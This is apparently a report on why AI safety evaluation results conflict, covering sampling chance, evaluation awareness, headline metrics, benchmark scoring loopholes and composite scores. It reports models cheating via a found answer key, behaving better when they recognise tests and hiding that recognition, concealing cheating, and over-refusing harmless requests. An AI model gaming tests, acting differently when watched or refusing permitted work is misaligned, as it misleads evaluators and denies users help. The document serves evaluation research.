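Conflicts over scoring are often the easiest to resolve, provided both teams kept their transcripts. One team can rescore both sets by a single rule, and any remaining difference has another cause. But rescoring can't settle which rule is right. METR had three defensible ways of counting even though it had all its own transcripts.

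### Chance

A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 trials is (1 − p)^50. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%, so a perfect result is still compatible with a true rate of about 6%. That 5.8% is the one-sided 95% upper limit, and the usual two-sided 95% interval extends slightly higher, to 7.1%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates the one-sided limit, so a claim that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim that it is below 0.1% needs about 3,000.

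Suppose a developer sees no failures in 50 trials and an outside team sees three in 50. One report may describe a clean result and the other a 6% failure rate, but the difference could be due to chance. If both teams face the same true failure rate and see three failures between them, one team will see all three about 24% of the time. The outside team would need to see six failures, with the developer still seeing none, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. These calculations also assume independent trials, and fifty rewordings of one request provide less information than fifty different requests.

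Repeating a test on the same model can also change its score. In Gautam and colleagues' study, for models with their safety training intact, the score from one run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100 on average. With nine runs the gap fell to 0.9 points, partly because those nine runs were among the ten. The single-run gap is still reason to distrust small differences between models tested only once.

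Few publications report enough to check whether a disagreement is due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If the intervals are wide, the results may not conflict, but they aren't reassuring either, because neither team knows the failure rate well. The sensible response is to run more trials. The three failures still happened, and if each could kill someone, an analyst shouldn't dismiss them because the difference between the teams was statistically insignificant.

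### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If this recognition changes the model's behaviour, a test that looks artificial and one that looks like ordinary work can give different results, even with the same safeguards, effort and scoring.

There is good evidence that models recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from developers. Anthropic used a method for interpreting a model's internal activity and found signs of recognition on about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

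Models don't always mention that they have recognised an evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites tests by UK AISI of two successive Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer that counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was declining.

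Donnelly and colleagues also tested whether researchers can detect silent recognition. They trained an open model to put a § sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to leave the recognition out of its written reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried reliably detected the recognition in the model's internal activity. But the model mostly flagged exam-style questions, marking 99.7% of items in a general knowledge test and only 5% of items in HarmBench, so the result may not carry over to the kinds of recognition that matter most for safety.

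The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is more mixed. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But the gap may arise because obvious hazards make models both more likely to suspect a test and more likely to act safely. Suspicion also does not always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated evaluation, but decided that it was probably expected to do the task, and carried it out.

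Experiments that add or remove a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises three. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised one model's refusal rate on one benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only limited effects in open reasoning models. However, deleting a model's remark about a test may not remove its recognition of the test, so their result doesn't rule out a larger effect from recognition that the model doesn't mention. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as one would expect if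 recognition had been reducing misbehaviour, but suppressing those features may have had other effects too.

On this evidence, the effect varies too much between models and tests for anyone to assume that it is zero or to apply a standard correction. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring it directly. They define the evaluation differential as

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions and P_D is its rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, comfortably below a limit of 10%. If ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5% + 20%, or 25%, and the model is well over the limit.

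More runs of the same test would only measure the 5% more precisely. Averaging results from test-like and ordinary settings doesn't help either, because a model that behaves safely in every test-like case and in no ordinary one has the same average as a model that behaves safely half the time in both. Evaluators have to present the same tasks in both settings, score them the same way and report the rates separately. That can be difficult because some tasks have no counterpart in ordinary use.

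Evaluation awareness therefore leaves a real conflict that rereading the reports will not settle. It can also hide a conflict if the model recognises every test and behaves better in all of them than in ordinary use. METR found the discovery of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR might become more worried if future models appear much better behaved, since they may have learned to avoid detection.

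### What corporate sustainability ratings can teach

An analyst who has found several causes of disagreement may want to know how much each contributed. Finance has a well-developed example. Rating agencies score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and investors use the scores to choose shares. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of 924 firms. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

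"Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" divides the disagreement between agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues into three parts. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement. These arise when agencies assess the same topic differently, for example by judging labour practices from staff turnover or from court cases. Differences in scope accounted for 38%, and arise when one agency covers a topic, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. Differences in weights, the importance each agency gives to each topic, accounted for only 6%.

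To get these figures, Berg and colleagues first sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and gave each firm an average score per category from each agency. They then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced each agency's overall rating. Finally, they compared the agencies in pairs. They attributed differences from categories that only one agency covered to scope. For the shared categories, they applied the same weights to both agencies and attributed the remaining difference to measurement. They attributed the rest to weights.

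As a simplified AI safety example, suppose that one index gives a model 0.90 for refusing harmful requests and 0.80 for resisting prompt injection, and averages them to get 0.85. Another gives it 0.70 for refusal and 0.40 for staying within its permissions, and averages those to get 0.55. Scope accounts for 0.20 of the 0.30 difference, because the topics that only one index covers contribute half of 0.80 − 0.40. Measurement accounts for the other 0.10, because the two refusal scores contribute half of 0.90 − 0.70. Weights contribute nothing, because both indexes give refusal a weight of one half. A debate about weights would therefore not address the source of the disagreement, as it largely would not have for the ESG ratings.

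The ESG percentages themselves don't carry over to AI. They varied widely even among the six agencies, with scope accounting for 81% of the disagreement between one pair and measurement for 79% between another. They also depend on how the researchers group the indicators. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies and attributed all the disagreement to scope. However, a second, independent set of categories did give results consistent with their own.

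The method would also be hard to apply to most safety scores. It needs ratings that combine many indicators, and far more rated objects than weights to estimate. Berg and colleagues had 924 firms, while Li and colleagues compared only twelve models. A single benchmark may have no topic weights to estimate. Different safeguards, unequal effort, chance and evaluation awareness would mostly end up in the measurement part, so an analyst would learn little from a large figure there about what to fix.

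Gautam and colleagues come closer to a breakdown for AI safety scores. They varied the model under test, the model that questioned it and the model that judged it. The model under test had the largest effect, as it should, with a partial eta-squared of 0.52, but the questioner (0.28) and the judge (0.25) also had substantial effects. Partial eta-squared is the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside the effects of the other factors, so the figures needn't add up to 1. They used the same eight scenarios throughout, all in Norwegian, so their figures don't measure how much disagreement comes from testing for different hazards.

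## Can one existing test serve as the headline?

A company can avoid many arguments about conflicting results by picking one test in advance and basing its release decision on it. It might announce that it will release its next agent only if the agent completes less than 5% of a named set of harmful tasks. Customers, regulators and the company's own engineers can understand that rule. They also don't have to agree on how to weight refusing harmful requests relative to telling the truth, as they would if the company averaged several scores.

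Choosing the test in advance also stops the company from picking the most flattering result later. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each of ten independent tests by luck. If the company runs all ten before choosing its headline, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of having at least one pass to report. If it names the test beforehand, the chance is 10%.

*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (EMEA, 2006), guidance from the European medicines regulator, says a trial should generally have only one primary variable, often called the primary endpoint. Researchers must name it in the trial's written plan and justify the choice. Redefining it after they learn which patients received the drug is almost always unacceptable. The definition must also be exact. "Mortality" is too vague because it could mean the share of patients alive on a fixed date or the length of survival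 over a period. Similarly, an AI company that promises a low attack success rate hasn't fixed its headline metric until it states the number of attempts and the judge. A trial can have other measurements, but the plan must limit their number and explain their role.

The case for a single test is strongest when the harm is narrow. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applied factor analysis to MultiJail, a test of harmful requests in several languages, and found one dominant factor. Models that refused one kind of harmful request tended to refuse the others, so a single score lost little information. A single test can also be cheap enough for a company to repeat on every version of a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's full score on several benchmarks from about ten items, choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers, which cut the cost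 by 97% to 99%.

### What the test has to do

A badly chosen test would have most of these advantages too. To deserve the role of headline metric, a test should meet four conditions:

- A model can't score well through trivial behaviour, such as giving the same answer every time.
- The test has room to distinguish between the models that the company is comparing.
- The score adds information beyond the model's general capability.
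- The score is linked to the harm that the company wants to prevent.

Benchmark designers often provide little evidence on these points. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what matters* and found that only about half came with a justification that they measured what they were supposed to.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined whether any of four agent benchmarks could substitute for the others when a developer chooses a model. Three, AgentHarm, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test how a model acts. The fourth, R-Judge, tests whether a model can recognise danger by having it label 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues ran up to 22 models from 2024–25, made by nine developers, using each benchmark's official code. They measured general capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA.

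They also collected three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks: success on 40 tasks in a simulated shop, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and safety on 50 forbidden requests under three published jailbreaks. Only five models have AgentDojo results, so the useful comparisons involve the other three benchmarks, which 18 models completed. The table shows five of the 18. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

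| Model | R-Judge: safe records labelled safe | R-Judge: balanced accuracy | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models, a different one scores best on each benchmark, so none of these scores can stand in for the others. Wang and colleagues don't take the disagreement as proof that any of the benchmarks is faulty.

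### Good scores for trivial behaviour

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the records a model labels unsafe that really are unsafe. Recall, R, is the share of the unsafe records that the model catches. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Consider a model that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals π, the share of all records that are unsafe. Substituting these values gives

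F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the model scores 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 real models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Under the formula, the same strategy would score 0.95 if 90% of the records were unsafe and 0.18 if 10% were.

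One of the real models, Llama-3.1-8B, comes close to this strategy. It labelled only 4% of the safe records safe. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, so the model's 0.52 in the table implies that it caught nearly all the unsafe ones. These figures give it an F1 of about 0.70. The F1 for o3-mini is almost the same, at 0.702, although it labelled 97% of the safe records correctly and caught a little over half of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy is therefore better than F1 at distinguishing a model that labels almost every record unsafe from one whose unsafe labels are usually right, because giving every record the same label always scores 0.5.

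AgentHarm has a different loophole. Its safety score is 1 minus the average share of each harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and one of the worst scores on GPQA. Some of its apparent safety may come from incompetence and would disappear in a more capable model that attempted the same harmful tasks.

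A model that refused everything would also get a perfect AgentHarm score. Wang and colleagues checked for this with a separate test of over-refusal and found almost no correlation with AgentHarm (−0.01, across 17 models), so blanket refusal probably doesn't explain most of the ranking. But it may explain some models' ranks. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, came second on AgentHarm and refused 60% of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test.

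InjecAgent scores can depend heavily on how invalid responses are counted. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 responses were valid, and the model resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would be 12% if every invalid response counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. A company that makes InjecAgent its headline metric has to choose how to count invalid responses before it sees the results.

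Developers can catch most such problems with little work. Before adopting a test, they can calculate what score a model would get if it always refused, always complied, always raised the alarm or produced nonsense. If any of these models would pass, the test needs a different scoring rule or a second measure reported with it.

### Room to distinguish models

A test can't rank models that all get nearly full marks. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score 1.00 over 2,680 prompts, while Grok 4.3 scores 0.72 and Mistral Large 0.17. The test separates weak models from strong ones but can't show which of the top two is safer. Because scores of 0.995 or higher round to 1.00, one of them could have failed completely on 13 prompts and the other on none.

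Item response theory shows how quickly a test loses its usefulness near the top. In the model that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the information that an item provides about a model's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where *a* is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. The information is greatest when P is 0.5. When P is 0.99, it is about 25 times smaller, so a developer would need roughly 25 times as many items of similar discrimination to estimate the model's ability equally well.

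The ceiling can also hide a real relationship between tests. Wang and colleagues first measured jailbreak safety with a single jailbreak, and 11 of the 22 models refused every request. After adjustment for general capability, the rank correlation between this measure and AgentHarm was 0.50. When they averaged results over three jailbreaks instead, no model had a perfect score and the correlation rose to 0.72.

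Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and put the scores on a common scale. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model beat the median one by less than 0.05. A company can apply this simple check to the models that compete with its own, and should repeat it often because models improve.

This condition matters less for a release decision than for a ranking. If a company has good reason to think that 99% is safe enough, it doesn't matter that every decent model reaches 99%. The test can still catch a new version that has become worse. But the company can't use the test to show that its product is getting safer or is safer than a rival's.

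### Safety or capability?

A safety score may rise just because models are becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the direction along which the models varied most on twelve capability benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

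The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues counted both as tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows its operators' goals. For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore have improved its "alignment" scores about as reliably by training a larger model as by working on safety.

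More capable models may really make fewer dangerous mistakes, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, so a safety test can be accurate even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. But then the score adds little to what the capability benchmarks already showed, and for misuse, greater capability can mean greater danger. A low correlation with capability isn't enough to show that a test measures safety, since the results of a coin toss would also be uncorrelated with capability.

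Desai and colleagues extended this work to more benchmarks and compared each with all the others. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other tests of the same property, but the direction of the correlation with capability varied. More capable models did worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests, so a company that used one of these as its headline metric might simply favour weak models. Li and colleagues also note early signs from several agent benchmarks that more capable models can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

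The clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One item describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that names the man might be prejudiced, or it might just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model, so it already serves as a headline metric for bias. But a company could improve it without making its model less prejudiced.

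Refusal tests measure something more distinct, but they trade off against over-refusal, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. How a benchmark is scored also matters. In Desai and colleagues' data, the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings was better predicted by whether both used a language model as the judge than by whether they tested the same property. Their main findings held for models from before and after October 2024, so they aren't limited to one generation.

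The formula used to calculate a safety score can determine how much it reflects capability. Using the same R-Judge answers, Wang and colleagues found that F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the share of safe records labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. Capability also leaves much of the variation in safety unexplained. In a larger set of about 40 models, the more capable ones scored anywhere from 0.01 to 1.00 on avoiding blackmail and leaks.

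*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) is weaker evidence against a link between capability and safety than it appears. Across ten models and ten languages, higher accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed the average for each model and each language. But removing each model's average removes the overall differences between models, which a ranking depends on. The remaining −0.03 shows only that models weren't noticeably safer in the languages where they were unusually capable.

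Gautam and colleagues used a more direct check, comparing safe models with copies stripped of their tendency to refuse, and large models with small ones. A good safety measure should respond strongly to the loss of refusals and weakly to model size. Their score for cooperation with human misuse did this, but their score for how realistic a scenario seemed did the reverse, so it would be a poor headline safety metric.

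### Finding a link to harm

Researchers usually look for a correlation across models to show that a test is linked to a harm, but many studies have too few models for this. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm safety and the share of safe R-Judge records labelled safe when they had results for seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models. It would have been easy to explain the first result as a trade-off in which cautious models refuse harmful tasks but also raise false alarms.

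Chance could easily have produced the first result. If two rankings of *n* models are unrelated, the standard deviation of their rank correlation is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. The first result, −0.64, is therefore only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. Wang and colleagues also drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The later result is also imprecise, since leaving out one developer at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

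They then compared the benchmarks with the three outside outcomes. To adjust for general capability, they removed the part of each ranking that the knowledge tests predicted and correlated what was left. The strongest correlation was 0.72, between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety, across 19 models. Its 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97 when they allowed for similarities between models from the same developer.

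This is encouraging for AgentHarm, but both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so we would expect some agreement. Two models also lacked usable AgentHarm results. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would have been 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was much weaker, at 0.13, and could easily be due to chance.

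After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found no detectable link between any of the three benchmarks and success on the shop tasks. The largest correlation was −0.23, for AgentHarm. This is a good result, because a safety test should measure something other than skill at ordinary work. However, with about 18 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers also ran each model only once per benchmark, planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and describe all their analyses as exploratory.

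On this evidence, AgentHarm could be a reasonable headline metric for the single question of whether an agent will carry out harmful requests. The company would also need to show that the agent can complete such tasks. R-Judge is harder to defend, even with a better formula, because an agent that recognises danger may not avoid it. Li and colleagues cite several benchmarks in which agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

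### When the measure improves and the outcome gets worse

AI safety benchmarks are like what medicine calls surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Lower blood pressure, for example, can stand in for fewer strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper. According to *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials*, 49% of the main trials behind new drug uses that US regulators approved between 2002 and 2012 had a surrogate as the primary endpoint.

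The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, showed how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. It tested whether suppressing frequent extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors would prevent sudden death. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a record of the trial's design, describes a preliminary stage in which patients took the drugs openly. Only patients who responded went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo, so the drugs had already reduced extra heartbeats in everyone being compared.

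The researchers stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. The researchers later stopped the trial of a third drug, moricizine, also because of excess deaths.

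If the primary endpoint had been the number of extra heartbeats, the drugs would have passed. The researchers found the harm because their primary endpoint was sudden cardiac death and they also counted deaths from all causes. The trial therefore supports fixing one endpoint in advance, provided the endpoint is the harm itself or has a well-tested link to it.

The trial doesn't show that surrogates usually fail. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly extended its result to patients with quite different heart conditions. But *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* describes another surrogate that failed: fluoride treatment for osteoporosis increased bone density but also increased the number of fractures.

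EMEA recognises three kinds of evidence for a surrogate: a plausible biological connection, studies showing that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials showing that treatments that change the surrogate also change the outcome accordingly. AgentHarm has a plausible connection to harm, because an agent that commits fraud in a test might well commit it for a real criminal. Its correlation with jailbreak safety is weak evidence of the second kind, because the outcome is another test rather than actual harm.

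Comparing existing models can't provide evidence from treatments, because the researchers haven't changed the models. To get that evidence, a developer could make a change that improves the AgentHarm score, then check whether a new red team finds fewer ways to misuse the agent and whether reports of real misuse fall. The developer would have to repeat the check for each new kind of safeguard. EMEA warns that a surrogate that works for one drug may not work for another that treats the same disease differently. Likewise, a better score may predict less misuse when a developer trains a model to refuse, but not when the developer adds a filter.

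## What happens when several scores are averaged into one?

If no single test covers enough of what could go wrong, a company can use a stated formula to combine several test scores into one, called a composite. The formula is usually an average, but the kind of average can determine which model ranks as safest. The table repeats the scores of the three invented models and adds two averages for each.

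| Model | Refusal | Prompt injection | Red team | Audit | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.830 | 0.779 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.813 | 0.804 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.743 | 0.742 |

A comes first under the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, but B comes first under the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together.

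For decades, statisticians who rank countries have had to choose how to combine several measures into one. A standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends ten steps, from defining what the composite should measure to presenting the result. For a safety score, the hardest parts are choosing the components, putting them on one scale, weighting them, combining them, and testing how far the result depends on those choices.

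### Choosing components and putting them on one scale

The OECD advises starting from what should be measured rather than from the data available. A developer that averaged the available safety benchmarks would get a composite weighted heavily toward English. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026, and 165 of them test only English.

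A metric's name is a poor guide to what it measures. In Solanke's catalogue, "safety score" means strict avoidance of leaks in one benchmark, safety for a particular user in another, and weighted medical safety in a third. Some attack success rates count every successful attack, while others remove duplicates or grade severity. Solanke hasn't systematically counted how often one name covers different metrics, but these examples show that a developer should read each definition before averaging.

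Some models will lack a result on one of the tests. In Li and colleagues' comparison of agents, Llama 4 Maverick had no AgentHarm result. When the results are converted to safety scores, Llama averages 50% on the other three benchmarks, while Grok 4.20 averages 54% on all four. Filling in a score of 20% for AgentHarm would give Llama a four-test average of 42.5%, and filling in 96% would give it 61.5%. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on the value the analyst chooses. The OECD recommends measuring how reliable any filled-in value is and documenting how it was chosen.

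Even complete results need a common scale. Two percentages may look comparable, but 90% on an easy test can mean less than 60% on a hard one. A common remedy is min-max scaling, which gives the worst model on each test 0 and the best 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

If the company scales the invented scores this way before taking the arithmetic mean, A gets 0.75, B 0.60 and C 0.25. A's lead over B grows from under 0.02 to about 0.15 because the audit loses influence. Its scores are more spread out than the others, so scaling stretches them less.

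Min-max scaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. Three models that refuse 99.0%, 99.5% and 100% of harmful requests would get 0, 0.5 and 1. The scaled scores change whenever a new model does better or worse than all the others. A company can avoid both problems by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for instance by assigning 0 to a failure rate it considers intolerable and 1 to a rate it considers negligible.

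### Weights are exchange rates

The arithmetic mean is a special case of the weighted average

composite = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where each *s* is a score, each *w* is its weight and the weights add up to 1. People usually think of a weight as a measure of importance. The OECD points out that in an average it works as an exchange rate, because it determines how much of one score makes up for a loss on another. With equal weights, a model that loses 0.10 on the audit can recover fully by gaining 0.10 on refusal. Someone who considers the two tests equally important might still reject that trade.

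Most composites use equal weights. Equal weighting is as much a choice as any other, though it looks neutral, and the OECD warns that it can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about what the weights should be. One alternative is to give each expert, say, 100 points to divide among the components. This works for about ten or twelve components at most, because experts struggle to compare more than that consistently.

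Another method, called "benefit of the doubt", scores each country using the weights that favor it most. Governments then can't complain that the weights were unfair to them, but many countries may end up with a perfect score. The invented models A, B and C would all get a perfect score of 1, because each has the highest weighted average under some set of weights.

If the audit has weight *w* and the other three tests share the rest equally, A has the highest arithmetic mean when *w* is below about 31%, B when it is between 31% and 56%, and C when it is above 56%. Equal weights give the audit 25%, so judging the audit to be slightly more important would put B first.

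A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with different reasonable choices. The OECD recommends varying the components, their scaling and how they are combined, as well as the weights. In its example, it ranked 23 countries on eight indicators of technological capacity, using five ways of setting the weights. Finland came first every time, once in a tie, while Norway placed anywhere from 5th to 16th. A reader could reasonably rely on Finland's place but not on Norway's. A safety composite should come with a similar analysis, especially if two models have close scores.

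### How a good score makes up for a bad one

In a composite, a good score on one measure can make up for a bad score on another. This is called compensation, and it explains why A beats B on the arithmetic mean. A oversteps its permissions on 60% of tasks and B on only 38%, which puts A 0.22 behind on the audit, but A's leads on the other three tests add up to 0.29.

The geometric mean compares ratios instead of differences. A's scores on the first three tests are each about 1.1 times B's, which multiplies to a combined ratio of 1.37. But B's audit score is 1.55 times A's, so B has the higher geometric mean. A would still catch up if its audit score rose from 0.40 to about 0.45, well short of B's 0.62. The geometric mean therefore still lets high scores offset a low one, but to a lesser extent. Setting a minimum for each score would prevent high scores from making up for one that falls below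 it.

The OECD compares arithmetic and geometric means using two countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the uneven country has a geometric mean of only 2.14. If each country raises its second indicator by one point, the geometric mean rises by 19% for the uneven country and 4% for the other. The geometric mean therefore gives a country more reason to improve its weakest area.

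In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched from an arithmetic mean to a geometric mean for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Under the arithmetic mean, high income could fully make up for poor health, and a country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 got the same result as one scoring 0.7 on all three. Under the geometric mean, the first country gets 0.62 and the second still gets 0.70. The change reflects the view that a serious shortfall in one area matters even when a country does well in the others.

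The same reasoning applies to safety scores, but the geometric mean has two drawbacks there. First, it is very sensitive to scores near zero. If Model A's audit score were 0.01, its geometric mean would be 0.31, and if it were 0.001, 0.17, but an audit of a hundred tasks can't distinguish between those two scores. Second, a single score of zero makes the composite zero.

The result also depends on whether the company averages success rates or failure rates. The geometric mean of A's failure rates (0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60) is 0.05, compared with 0.16 for B and 0.26 for C. This puts A back in first place, because its low failure rates on three tests pull the mean down far more than the high one raises it. The arithmetic mean gives the same order either way. A company that uses the geometric mean to penalise weak results has to apply it to success rates.

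### Counting one property twice

When two benchmarks measure the same property, that property counts twice in the composite. For example, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test refusal, so if they were two of five equally weighted benchmarks, refusal would make up about 40% of the composite rather than 20%.

Adding more benchmarks of one kind can change which model ranks first. Suppose the company adds two more refusal benchmarks to the invented set, and each model gets the same score on them as on the first. The geometric mean now puts A ahead, at 0.844 to B's 0.835, although there is no new evidence about how either model behaves on other kinds of task. A developer could therefore improve its product's rank by adding tests of whatever the product does well.

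Averaging several metrics from one benchmark can cause the same problem. Solanke found benchmarks that report several headline numbers from nearly the same set of runs. An average of those numbers would appear to combine several pieces of evidence, even though most of the evidence came from one experiment.

Dropping one of every pair of highly correlated tests isn't always right, because the two may measure different things. The OECD gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, both measures of how ready businesses are for electronic commerce. They correlated at 0.88 in 2003, but arguably measured different aspects of how firms adopt technology. Similarly, a test of requests for malware and a test of requests for bomb-making instructions might rank models alike today but differently once developers improve one kind of refusal. A reasonable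 solution is to keep both tests, average them into a refusal score, and combine that score with the scores for other properties.

### The price of a refusal

The factor analysis of eight benchmarks showed that refusal and over-refusal scores move in opposite directions, so anyone who combines them into one score has to decide how much answering a harmful request should count relative to refusing a harmless one.

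With equal weights, 1 percentage point on the refusal score counts the same as 1 percentage point on the over-refusal score, but the two points can represent very different numbers of requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. One percentage point is therefore 1 harmful request on the refusal score and 999 harmless requests on the over-refusal score, so the composite gives one harmful answer the same weight as 999 needless refusals.

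Equal weights may be too lenient if the harmful answer helps someone make a pathogen, and much too strict if it contains a crude joke. The right exchange rate between harmful answers and refusals depends on how severe the harm is, how much the answer adds to what a person could find elsewhere, and what people lose when the model refuses them. Statistics can help estimate these quantities, but someone still has to judge how much each matters. The company should state the rate in numbers of requests, because few people would realise what "equal weights" implies here.

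Another option is to score the two behaviours together. Solanke describes NESSiE, a benchmark that pairs a task where the model must withhold forbidden information with one where it must give authorised information. Its joint metric gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always refuses would average 50% across the two tasks but score 0% on the joint metric. A model that gets 80% on each would score between 60% and 80%, depending on whether its failures fall on the same pairs. Joint scoring is a good way to catch trivial strategies, but it still involves the value judgement that a leak and a needless refusal are equally bad.

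### When a new model reorders the old ones

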